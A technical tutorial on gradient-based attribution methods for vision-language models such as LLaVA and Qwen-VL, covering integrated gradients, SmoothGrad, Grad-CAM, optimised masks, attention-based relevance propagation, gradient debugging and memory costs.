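Gradient times input, summed over a patch, gives exactly the same number at the pixels as at the patch embedding (before the encoder adds its position vectors), because CLIP's first layer is a plain matrix multiplication. The two differ when a method takes magnitudes before summing, since positive and negative pixel attributions then no longer cancel.

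Attributing to visual tokens takes less compute, because the encoder can run with gradients off, and it allows image and text attributions to be compared directly. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study how an image affects a model's rating of a word, such as a rating of how concrete it is. It applies Captum's integrated gradients at the first block of the language model, with the logit of the model's predicted next token as the target. It then sums the attribution over the text tokens and over the visual tokens, and compares the totals.

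Stopping the gradient at the visual tokens loses information about location, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. Identifying the pixels behind an answer therefore requires a backward pass through the encoder. The visual tokens are the better endpoint for comparing the image with the question, or for deciding which visual tokens to remove in a follow-up test.

Where to take the gradient depends on the architecture. In the Gemma 4 model without an encoder, visual tokens give locations as good as those from patch embeddings. In Qwen3-VL, a gradient taken only at the language model's input misses the visual features that enter at its first three layers. To include them, one should either backpropagate to the pixels or collect gradients at every entry point.

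### When the gradient is missing or wrong

PyTorch returns None instead of a gradient when the path back to the image is broken. In *grad should not equal None here*, a user of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 reports getting None even after marking the input as differentiable and asking PyTorch to keep its gradient. This can happen when code runs the vision encoder with gradient recording off because its developers never meant to train the encoder. Another possible cause is reusing the stored keys and values from the generation step, which enter the second run as constants. To find the break, one can follow the tensors from the pixels to the logits and look for the first that does not require a gradient.

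**Preprocessing.** Resizing and cropping usually happen in image libraries that PyTorch cannot differentiate through, so the original photo's gradient is None even if the photo is marked as differentiable. Marking the processed pixels instead gives a gradient, which is enough for a plain gradient map, as in the pseudocode. Methods that optimise a mask over the original photo also need gradients through the preprocessing, so Xing and colleagues rewrote the cropping step as tensor operations for these methods.

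**Tiling and variable resolution.** LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, fits each photo to one of five sizes, which MindNLP's *llava next* lists as 336 by 672, 672 by 336, 672 by 672, 1,008 by 336 and 336 by 1,008. *Expand inputs in processors for VLMs* (zucchini-nlp, 2024), a change to Hugging Face's library, counts three kinds of visual tokens: the thumbnail's, the tiles' without padding, and one "newline" vector at the end of each row. For the 1,200 by 900 photo this gives 576 + 1,728 + 36 = 2,340. The newline vectors stand for no pixels and have to be removed before reshaping. Otherwise the reshaping fails with an error, or each row shifts one place further than the row above and the mug appears as a diagonal smear. The scores of the thumbnail and the tiles then have to be added at matching locations.

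Some of these failures affect only certain images. In *Error when creating inputs_embeds for certain images*, Maximal describes an error in LLaVA-NeXT that occurred with some images regardless of the prompt. Miscounting tokens for unusual image sizes would produce this pattern, but other faults could too. One quick check is to run the code on a square, a wide and a tall image.

**Pixel values and input embeddings together.** Attributing an answer to the image and the question at once seems to require two differentiable inputs, the pixel values and the word embeddings. In *Integrated gradients for explainability of VLMs*, Nico tried to pass both to LLaVA using Captum, but the 2024 code raised an explicit error. zucchini-nlp explained that the model used to find the image positions by searching the token IDs for a placeholder, and embeddings contain no token IDs.

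Hugging Face's current interface can also find the placeholders from the word vectors, and raises an error if their number differs from the number of visual tokens. It recognises a placeholder by its exact vector. Integrated gradients blends the input with a baseline, and if the blend includes the placeholders, the search finds none of them. Leaving those positions unblended avoids this problem. So does computing the visual tokens separately, inserting them among the word vectors by hand and passing in only the combined sequence. Jiang and colleagues' endpoint at the first block also avoids it, because by then the model has merged the visual tokens with the word vectors. Captum's own example for generative VLMs, *Image Segment Attribution for Multi-Modal LLMs*, covers regions of a photo and rescores Gemma 4's answer instead of using gradients.

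**Discrete image tokenisers.** Some models, such as Meta's Chameleon, replace each part of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny change in a pixel almost never changes which entry is chosen, so the true derivative is zero, and if the code passes only the entry's number to the language model, the pixel gradient is None. The gradient can still be computed for the vectors that represent the chosen entries. Developers sometimes carry it back to the image by copying it unchanged across the codebook step, but the result is an approximation that the finite-difference check below cannot confirm.

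Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention writes out the full matrix of attention weights, while optimised (fused) versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. Plain gradients work with either, but methods that combine gradients with attention need the weights. A fused version may return nothing when the weights are requested. For PyTorch's built-in version, *Add support for sdpa* instead describes a warning and a switch to the slower basic code. Loading the model with the attention setting "eager" selects the basic version from the start.

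Small gradients can underflow in float16, the two-byte number format in which Hugging Face's LLaVA example loads the model. The smallest positive float16 value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a derivative of 2 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero, and the map shows patches of exact zeros instead of small, irregular values. Multiplying the score by 1,024 before the backward pass and dividing the gradient by 1,024 afterwards, in four-byte precision, preserves such values. The bfloat16 format also uses two bytes and covers a far wider range, but has fewer digits of precision. Saturation can look similar, but it produces small values more often than exact zeros, and switching from the log-probability to the logit usually restores the map.

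A gradient that exists can still be wrong, and the most direct test is to change one input number and measure the effect. For an input value x and a small step ε, the central difference

[score(x + ε) − score(x − ε)] / 2ε

should be close to the gradient entry for x. Suppose the backward pass gives 0.020 for the red value of one pixel on the mug. With ε = 0.05, the log-probability of "red" might be −0.10436 after the step up and −0.10636 after the step down. The difference of 0.002, divided by 0.10, is 0.020, and the entry passes.

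Checking the gradient against a finite difference needs four-byte precision. In bfloat16, a logit near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125, so an effect of 0.002 disappears. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so it may be easier to debug the code on a smaller model of the same family. Picking an entry with a large gradient and trying two or three step sizes also helps. Curvature causes a mismatch that shrinks as the step gets smaller, while rounding causes one that grows.

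If the gradient and the central difference have opposite signs, that suggests the code differentiated the loss. If they differ by a factor of 1,024, someone forgot to undo the scaling. In LLaVA-1.5, a factor of about 69 suggests that one number refers to the photo's 0-to-255 colour values and the other to the processed ones, since the processor divides by 255 and then by roughly 0.27. If the central difference is clearly above zero and the gradient is zero, part of the path is missing. Passing this check shows that the derivative is correct, but not that it is a good measure of what the model relied on.

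### Fitting the backward pass into memory

If the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model are left unfrozen, an ordinary backward pass stores a derivative for each one. At two bytes per derivative, this takes 14 gigabytes that attribution never uses, on top of the 14 for the weights themselves. Memory use jumps during the first backward pass and stays high afterwards. Freezing the weights prevents this, as does asking PyTorch for the derivative with respect to the pixels alone.

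Attention can take up even more. Hugging Face's interface returns one matrix per layer and head, with a row and a column for every token. A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore stores

32 × 32 × n² × 2 bytes

for a sequence of n tokens.

| Tokens in the sequence | Memory for all attention weights |
|---|---|
| 600 (the mug photo in LLaVA-1.5 with a short question) | 0.7 GB |
| 1,000 | 2 GB |
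| 2,400 (the same photo in LLaVA-NeXT) | 12 GB |
| 4,000 | 33 GB |

A method that also keeps the gradient of every attention weight needs twice as much memory. Fused attention avoids storing the matrices, so it is a good choice for plain gradients, with the basic version used only for methods that need the weights. The logits can also take up a lot of memory. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a sequence of 4,000, they fill 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Hugging Face's logits_to_keep setting restricts them to the positions needed, which for "red" is just one.

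Checkpointing reduces the remaining memory use. Normally the forward pass keeps the intermediate values of every layer for the backward pass. With checkpointing, it keeps only the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forward again from its saved input, uses the recomputed values and discards them. At 4,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the saved inputs of 32 layers take up about 1 gigabyte. The attention matrices of the layer being recomputed take up about 1 more, compared with 33 gigabytes for keeping those of all the layers. The recomputation adds roughly one extra forward pass.

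In Hugging Face's library, checkpointing takes effect only in training mode. In evaluation mode, the setting doesn't reduce memory use and raises no error. Training mode can also switch on dropout, which randomly zeroes internal values, so the user should set dropout to zero and confirm that two identical runs give the same score. Checkpointing doesn't help if the code outputs all the attention matrices, because they must stay in memory until the end.

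These sums give a lower bound. Chen and colleagues measured 97 gigabytes of memory for one gradient-based method on a 7-billion-parameter model. In *IG for VQA using VLMs from transformers*, a user with a 15-gigabyte graphics card asked whether someone with a bigger one could run integrated gradients with more than two steps. But each step is a separate forward and backward pass, so code that runs the steps one after another and adds up the gradients needs no more memory for fifty steps than for one.

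## From gradients to maps: integrated gradients, activation maps and optimised masks

A gradient can pass the finite-difference check and still give the mug a score of zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) shows how this happens with a function of one input:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

F rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Moving the input from 0 to 2 raises F by 1, but the derivative at 2 is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the rise to the input. This problem, called saturation, also shrinks the gradient on the mug when a model already assigns "red" a probability near 1.

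Multiplying the gradient by the input takes almost no extra computation, but it doesn't help here, since 2 × 0 is still 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that both methods can give an important feature a score of zero. They fail a requirement called sensitivity, under which a feature must get a non-zero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. On images, gradient times input also depends on which colour zero represents. In LLaVA-1.5's processed pixels that colour is close to mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel scores almost nothing however much the model relies on it.

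Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits removes saturation from the final softmax, but not saturation inside the network. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on the mug, a small change to the mug hardly affects that weight.

The other problem is noise. The function f(x) = x + 0.03 sin(100x) is a straight line with a ripple. The ripple changes f by at most 0.03, but the derivative, 1 + 3 cos(100x), swings between −2 and 4. For a similar reason, two neighbouring pixels of the same red can get opposite signs in a gradient map of the mug, and the map looks like scattered dots.

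### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over n copies of the input, each with different random noise ε added:

SmoothGradⱼ = (1/n) × Σᵢ ∂f(x + εᵢ)/∂xⱼ, with εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

For the rippled line, noise with σ = 0.03 spans several bumps, and the average slope over very many copies is within 0.04 of the true slope of 1. With 50 copies the typical error is about 0.3, and halving it takes 200 copies. Each copy needs a forward and a backward pass.

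SmoothGrad does little about saturation. At x = 2, noise with σ = 0.1 never reaches the sloping part of F, so the average gradient remains 0. With σ = 1, about 16 per cent of the copies fall below 1, and the average gradient rises to 0.16. Noise that strong would also make a photo hard to recognise, and the map would describe how the model handles noise. A simple safeguard is to run the model on a few noisy copies and confirm that it still answers "red".

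### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed adding up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average derivative along the line, so with a single input and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is Ancona and colleagues' identity for the effect of removing that input. With many inputs, integrated gradients changes them all together, so for an image and a black baseline, the line is a series of copies of the photo at increasing brightness.

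A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points. Placing each point in the middle of its step gives these results for F, from baseline 0 to x = 2:

| Steps | Points | Slopes | Attribution (2 × average slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33, 1, 1.67 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4, 1.8 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |

Four steps recover the rise of 1 exactly. Three steps don't, because the middle point falls on the kink at x = 1, where F has no single slope. PyTorch uses a slope of 0 there, and a slope of 1 would give a rise of 1.33. Five steps have the same problem, so adding a few steps doesn't always help, but the error becomes small with many steps.

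In this example the right answer is known in advance. For a VLM it isn't, but the total is. Write g(α) for the score at a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0) and each term on the right into an attribution:

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

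This property is called completeness. Checking it takes two forward passes, one on the photo and one on the baseline. Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.90 for the photo and 0.02 for a black baseline image. The log-probability differs by 3.81, so the attributions should add up to 3.81. If eight steps give a total of 2.9, about a quarter of the change is missing and the map needs more steps. Captum can return this gap as the "convergence delta".

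A small gap is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate map, because errors in different patches can cancel in the total. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps patch by patch reveals such errors. The number of steps needed depends on how abruptly the score changes. If the model can already recognise a red mug at a fifth of the photo's brightness, most of the change happens early on the line, and only one or two of eight evenly spaced points fall there. The other points lie where the score is flat, but derivatives there can still be positive for some pixels and negative for others, which adds noise to the map without affecting the total. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines whether the part of the line where the score changes steeply dominates the result, as the usual argument for the method assumes.

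Completeness also doesn't single out one correct map. For f = x₁ × x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in a straight line gives each input 0.5. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires. The original paper defended the straight line as the only path with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. It gives new sets of conditions that do pick out integrated gradients, one of which combines completeness with linearity and two further requirements. The choice of path therefore has a mathematical justification, but it depends on axioms that a user may not care about.

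### Choosing a baseline for the image

Each attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that equals the baseline scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks, but then the pixels of a black mug score zero even when the model answers "black". Running the method again from a white baseline and averaging the two maps lets those pixels receive a nonzero score, but takes twice the computation.

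The values used for black also have to be those that preprocessing produces. In LLaVA-1.5, these are about −1.79 for red, −1.75 for green and −1.48 for blue, not zero.

The sum of the attributions depends on the baseline. If a heavily blurred photo still shows a reddish smear, "red" may have a probability of 0.30 there, compared with 0.02 for a black image. The attributions then add up to 1.10 instead of 3.81, because they cover only what the sharp photo adds to the blurred one, which already contains much of the evidence for the colour. A black or white baseline is therefore more informative for questions about colour, while blur suits questions about shape or text. Whichever baseline the user picks, its score should be reported next to the map.

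### Chat templates and the split between image and text

A VLM's chat template adds markers for the start and end of each turn to the user's question, and often a system instruction. Replacing the whole prompt with zeros produces a sequence unlike anything in the model's training data. Part of the attribution then goes to the markers because restoring them makes the input look like a conversation again.

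In their study of word ratings, Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using a structure-preserving baseline. They left the template and special tokens in place, replaced the user's text with padding tokens and the picture with a black image, and used eight steps. At the word embeddings, every template token scores exactly zero because it is the same in the input and the baseline. After the first block of the language model, a template token may get a small score because attention has mixed in some of the user's text.

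The study asked five VLMs to rate about 2,100 English words for concreteness and a similar number for how easily they call up a mental image. Each word came with no picture, a white image, random noise, a photo retrieved for the word or a photo retrieved for a different word. The picture should not affect the rating, which concerns only the word, but photos retrieved for the word often raised it. On a five-point scale, Qwen2.5-VL's typical error (root mean square) for abstract words rose from 0.77 without a picture to 1.07 with a photo from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For concrete words, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.82 because higher ratings were closer to the truth for those words.

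Fifty participants rated 500 of the words for mental imagery on a seven-point scale, with either a white image or an ImageNet photo. Photos that annotators judged unrelated to the word raised the human ratings by an average of only 0.05, compared with 0.44 for Qwen2.5-VL.

The researchers then used integrated gradients to see how much of one rating, for the word "nature", came from the picture. People rate the word's concreteness at 2.92.

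| Picture shown with "nature" | Qwen2.5-VL's rating | Share of attribution on the image |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0.2% |
| Random noise | 3 | 4.5% |
| ImageNet photo | 5 | 7.8% |
| Wikimedia photo | 5 | 9.9% |

The image's share rises with the error, as expected if the photo caused the error. But more than 90 per cent of the attribution still falls on the text, even though replacing a white image with a photo changed the rating by two points. Someone who saw only the attribution split for the ImageNet photo might conclude that the picture hardly mattered.

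Some of this comes from how the study computed the shares. It attributed the logit of whichever rating the model chose, so the upper two rows show attributions for "3" and the lower two show attributions for "5". Using the logit of "5" minus the logit of "3" in all four rows would have tested directly what pushed the rating up. The shares also add up absolute values, which discards the sign. If two visual tokens score +2 and −2 and the text scores +1, the image gets 80 per cent of the attribution although its net effect is zero. The shares also come from one word and one wording of the prompt, so they illustrate the behavioural result but add little evidence for it. The comparison between pictures, which needs no gradients, is stronger evidence that photos affect the ratings.

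### Contrastive integrated gradients in GrAInS

A target that compares two answers is the starting point of GrAInS, a method for steering, which means adding vectors to a model's internal values to change what it writes. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, apply integrated gradients to

f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(rejected answer | x)

where x contains the visual tokens and the text tokens. For the mug, the answers could be "red" and "orange". Summing the attributions over the dimensions of each token's vector gives one signed score per token. A positive score means the token favours the preferred answer, and a negative score means it favours the rejected one.

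For VLMs, the method takes the 20 most positive and the 20 most negative tokens. It replaces each group with a baseline, records how the internal values at the last position change, and combines these changes over 50 examples into one steering vector per layer. On MMHal-Bench, a test for invented content in answers about images, steering lowered the rate of such answers from 0.624 to 0.514 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT). Computing the attributions, recording the changes and building the vectors took 302 seconds for 50 image examples on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

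Those six seconds reflect a small number of steps, five for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and ten for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The published formula also evaluates the gradient at the end of each step instead of the middle. Five such steps give 0.8 instead of 1 for the function F above. That may be good enough for finding the top 20 tokens, but a map that someone will read patch by patch needs the completeness check.

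Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many of the top tokens were visual in SPA-VL, a dataset of safety-related questions about images. Fewer than a fifth were visual in 31.4 per cent of the samples, and more than four fifths were in 26.2 per cent. In the remaining 42.4 per cent, the share lay in between. A method that scores only image tokens would therefore miss the most influential tokens in many samples.

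In LLaVA-NeXT the mug photo produces 2,340 visual tokens, against perhaps 50 for the text, so about 98 per cent of a random top 20 would be visual. Text tokens appear in the top 20 far more often than that would predict. But the credit for a mug is spread over dozens of patches, while the word "colour" may be a single token, so counting top tokens understates the influence of large objects. Adding up the signed scores for the whole image and the whole text would avoid this.

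The same work compares the steered model's accuracy under different ways of choosing the tokens. The figures are averages over three text-only tasks with Llama 3.1.

| How the tokens were chosen | Average accuracy after steering |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.1% |
| At random | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.8% |

This order matches the predictions from the arguments about noise and saturation, but the evidence for VLMs is indirect. The tests used no images, random tokens already produced a gain, and SmoothGrad came out slightly ahead on one of the three tasks. One reason given for preferring integrated gradients is also mistaken. Nguyen and colleagues write that plain gradients lack implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function get the same map. Plain gradients do have this property, as Sundararajan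 and colleagues state, because they depend only on the function.

Integrated gradients did less well on visual tokens. In the blanking experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, an object's outline was a better predictor of which tokens LLaVA-1.5 depended on. One possible reason is that integrated gradients scores tokens along a line of blended inputs, while the experiment removed whole groups of tokens.

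### Activation maps: Grad-CAM and LLaVA-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the internal vectors themselves as well as their gradients. It was developed for convolutional image classifiers, in which each channel applies the same filter at every position of the image. For a layer with activation A(p, c) at position p and channel c, and a target score z, it computes

w(c) = average over positions p of ∂z/∂A(p, c)

map(p) = max(0, Σ over c of w(c) × A(p, c))

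Suppose there are only two channels, with weights 0.3 and −0.1. A patch of the mug with activations 2 and 1 scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A patch of the orange lamp with activations 1 and 4 scores 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which the maximum turns into 0. The map therefore shows only evidence for the answer. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass. Averaging the gradient over positions makes the result smoother than a plain gradient map.

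*From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) adapted this to VLMs as LLaVA-CAM. The target is the sum of the logits of all the answer's tokens. The method takes the activations and gradients at one layer, keeps the positions of the 576 visual tokens and arranges them in a square. It repeats this for several copies of the photo with random noise, averages the maps and divides by the maximum. Dividing by the maximum gives every map a bright spot, even when the model answers without using the photo. The log-likelihood ratio between the real and the blurred photo shows whether the model used the photo.

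Where the maps focus depends largely on the layer. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA-1.5's maps focused on the relevant region in the early layers and scattered from about layer 12 of 32. They scattered around layer 18 on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, and around layer 30 for image captions. The researchers then removed all 576 visual tokens from the point of scattering onwards to test whether they still mattered. Accuracy rose from 65.0 to 66.5 per cent on ScienceQA and from 59.3 to 60.0 per cent on TextVQA.

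Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are largely redundant in the deeper layers. The answer can still depend on the image there, because by layer 12 the text positions have had many layers in which to absorb information from the photo, and removing the visual tokens afterwards doesn't erase it. A scattered map from layer 25 may therefore mean only that the information has moved, so a map should use a layer before the point where removing the visual tokens stops having an effect.

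The decoder's last layer is a particularly bad choice. After its attention step, nothing passes between positions, so its output vectors for the visual tokens can't affect the logit of "red" and their gradient is exactly zero. If the software averages gradients over all positions, the weights come from the text positions alone, but the map can still look plausible once they are multiplied by the visual tokens' activations. *SurgXBench* (2025), a test of VLMs on surgical images, describes computing Grad-CAM for one output token from the decoder's last layer. Anyone reproducing such a map should use that layer's input or an earlier layer, and check that the gradient at the visual tokens is not zero. A similar problem arises with the final layer of the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, because the model never uses that layer.

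Zhang and colleagues found the maps clearest just after the normalisation step that follows attention. They judged this by eye, which favours settings that highlight what a person expects to see. Choosing the layer by a deletion test on a few dozen examples would be safer. They acknowledge that they tried only models of about 7 billion parameters, and that such a map may not capture how text and image interact. *SurgXBench* likewise treats its maps for LLaVA as a soft measure of interpretability. Chen and colleagues criticise LLaVA-CAM for being sensitive to the choice of layer.

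### Optimising a mask

The methods so far turn derivatives into a map by a fixed formula. Another approach uses gradients to search for the map directly, looking for a small region that destroys the answer when blurred and restores it when everything else is blurred. iGOS++ (integrated-gradient optimised saliency, with "++" marking an improved version) does this for image classifiers, and Xing and colleagues adapted it to open-ended answers.

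Their mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each part of the photo I. A value of 1 keeps the photo, and 0 replaces it with the blurred version Ĩ. The method minimises

f(M·I + (1 − M)·Ĩ) − f((1 − M)·I + M·Ĩ) + λ₁‖1 − M‖₁ + λ₂e^(−γt)‖1 − M‖₂ + λ₃BTV(M)

Here f is the summed log-probability of the answer tokens that the log-likelihood ratio identifies as dependent on the image. The first term is the score with the chosen region blurred, which should be low, and the second is the score with only that region sharp, which should be high. The attribution map is 1 − M, which marks the region blurred in the search.

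The λ₁ term penalises the size of the region, because otherwise the search could blur the whole photo. The bilateral total variation (BTV) term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, because a search that can set every pixel freely may find a speckled pattern that disrupts the model's output without covering anything relevant. The λ₂ term makes the problem smoother at the start of the search and then fades, which reduces the risk of getting stuck in a poor solution. The default weights are λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 10, with a decay rate γ of 0.2.

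The fading term is easy to get wrong. On MMVP, the term improved the insertion score from 0.794 to 0.811, but raising λ₂ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the score to 0.705. On MMStar and CV-Bench, leaving the term out made almost no difference.

The original iGOS++ optimises separate masks for removing and restoring regions and then multiplies them. This gave slightly better results here too, with an insertion score of 0.965 on MMStar, compared with 0.953 for a single mask. But it took 19.1 seconds per sample instead of 7.4, so Xing and colleagues used the single mask.

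They also tried three baselines. Blur gave the best insertion scores on all three datasets. On MMVP it scored 0.811, compared with 0.696 for random noise and 0.644 for a blank image. The deletion scores were closer, and on CV-Bench noise did slightly better than blur. The usual argument for blur is that blurred photos resemble a model's training images more closely than blank ones do. However, the insertion test also starts from a baseline image, so if that image changed along with the mask's baseline, part of the difference may come from the test.

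The mask outperformed the other gradient-based methods on every model and dataset. The table shows the results on MMVP for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model that processes images at several resolutions. Iterated integrated attributions is a method related to integrated gradients.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: deletion (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5: insertion (higher is better) | LLaVA-OneVision: deletion | LLaVA-OneVision: insertion |
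|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| Optimised mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

The comparison favours the mask, because it is the only method that directly optimises something very close to these two scores. The ranking of the other methods depends on the model. Iterated integrated attributions nearly matched the mask on LLaVA-1.5 but fell far behind it on LLaVA-OneVision, where their deletion score was worse than Grad-CAM's. A method that worked on an older model with a fixed grid of patches needs testing again on a model that cuts images into tiles.

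Xing and colleagues then used the masks to study the models. Changing the vision encoder significantly affected where the masks fell (p = 0.0008), but changing the size of the language model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in LLaVA-OneVision, did not (p = 0.12). This suggests a map from a small model may carry over, at least roughly, to a larger one with the same encoder, although the test could have missed a real difference.

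Some of the masks explained mistakes. When asked for the colour of a flower, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yellow", and the mask lay on the yellow centre instead of the petals. In other cases the mask lay on the right region but the answer was still wrong, especially for questions about spatial relations and reasoning. The masks overlapped by about 1 per cent with maps of where people looked when answering similar questions, and the rank correlation was about −0.2. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the penalty on mask size favours small regions, while people look around the image. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how differently models and people process images.

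The method fails when the answer is about as likely for the blurred photo as for the real one, because there is almost nothing to optimise. It also needs a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-CAM and the adapted iGOS++ on captions and MMVP questions.

| Model | Task | LLaVA-CAM | Adapted iGOS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | Captions | 37 GB, 15 s | 48 GB, 36 s |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | Questions | 34 GB, 12 s | 93 GB, 35 s |
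| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Captions | 47 GB, 22 s | 97 GB, 63 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Questions | 38 GB, 15 s | 33 GB, 31 s |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | Captions | 82 GB, 54 s | 61 GB, 40 s |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | Questions | 27 GB, 21 s | 62 GB, 34 s |

LLaVA-CAM on captions used the most memory on the smallest model. On LLaVA-1.5, iGOS++ used almost twice as much memory for questions as for captions, although that model always turns an image into 576 tokens. These differences probably come more from the software than from the methods. Freezing the weights, checkpointing and running noisy copies one at a time should reduce memory use. On a 24-gigabyte card, the most realistic option for a 7-billion-parameter model is integrated gradients at the visual tokens, run one step at a time, with enough steps to pass the completeness check.

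## Combining gradients with attention, and propagating relevance backwards

Integrated gradients handles the language model as a single function, without showing how information travels inside it. Positions in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so the attention weights look like a record of which patches the model used. In each attention head, the output at position i is a weighted sum:

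oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value vector that the head computes from position j, and the weights Aᵢⱼ sum to 1 over j. Plotting the weights from the last position to the visual tokens gives a heat map without a backward pass. But a weight is only the amount of vⱼ that enters the sum, so we can't tell from it whether vⱼ makes "red" more likely, less likely or neither.

The derivative of the target score z with respect to the weight does. By the chain rule,

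∂z/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ, where gᵢ = ∂z/∂oᵢ

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.70 on a patch of bare wall and 0.20 on the mug, and the derivatives are 0.01 and 3. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 0.007 for the wall and 0.6 for the mug, so the mug now ranks higher. Large weights on unimportant tokens are common. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) describes these "attention sinks" as a few tokens whose weights are orders of magnitude above those of meaningful ones. The weights at the last position are also the same whichever word one asks about, so they can't explain why the model preferred "red" to "orange", but the gradient of the difference between the two logits can.

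The product measures what a head read from the mug, but not why the head attended to the mug. It also treats the weights as independent, although a head can attend more to one patch only by attending less to others. If all 576 value vectors were identical, shifting attention among the patches would not change the head's output, yet each patch would still get a score in proportion to its weight.

### Following relevance through several layers

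Information from the photo often reaches the answer indirectly. Attention moves some of it to the words of the question in one layer, and from there to the last position in a later layer. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduced a way to track these routes, and most later methods build on it.

For each layer, the method first merges the heads into one matrix:

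Ā = average over heads of max(0, ∂z/∂A × A)

Suppose one head has an attention weight of 0.5 and a derivative of 1.6 at some entry, so their product is 0.8. A second head has a weight of 0.9 and a derivative of −0.5, so its product is −0.45, which taking the maximum with 0 changes to 0. Averaging the two heads gives a merged entry of 0.4. The second head adds nothing to this entry despite its larger attention weight, so the map doesn't show its evidence against the answer.

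The method then keeps a relevance matrix R, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. R starts as the identity matrix, because before any attention each position contains only its own information. Each self-attention layer, from first to last, updates it:

R ← R + Ā · R

This example uses an invented model with two layers and three tokens: a patch of the mug, the word "colour" and the last position, which predicts "red". The table lists the nonzero rows of Ā. In layer 2, only the last position has a nonzero row, because there is no later layer to carry information from the other positions to the answer.

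| Layer and receiving position | From the mug | From "colour" | From the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "colour" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, last position | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 2, last position | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

After layer 1, the row of R for "colour" is (0.4, 1, 0) and the row for the last position is (0.1, 0.2, 1). Layer 2 adds to the last position's row

0.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0.1, 0.2, 1) = (0.32, 0.54, 0.2)

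The final row is (0.42, 0.74, 1.2), so the mug scores 0.42. Of this, 0.2 comes from the last position attending directly to the mug, 0.1 in each layer. Another 0.2 comes through "colour", and 0.02 through what the last position had already stored. A map of direct attention would miss more than half of the mug's score.

Only the last row matters for the answer, and one can compute it without the full matrix. The calculation starts with the row (0, 0, 1) and works backwards through the layers, multiplying the current row by each layer's Ā and adding the result to that row. Layer 2 gives (0.1, 0.5, 1.2) and layer 1 gives (0.42, 0.74, 1.2), as before. For 4,000 tokens, this takes 16 million multiplications per layer instead of 64 billion.

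LLaVA, Qwen-VL and other models that put image and text in one sequence need only this rule. Models with cross-attention, where text positions read from a separate set of image positions, need separate matrices for text-to-text, image-to-image and text-to-image relevance. The text-to-image matrix starts at zero. When cross-attention from text to image occurs, the update is

R(text, image) ← R(text, image) + R̄(text, text)ᵀ · Ā · R̄(image, image)

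The bars on R mean that the method subtracts the identity matrix from R, scales each row to sum to 1, and adds the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and what it absorbed from other tokens.

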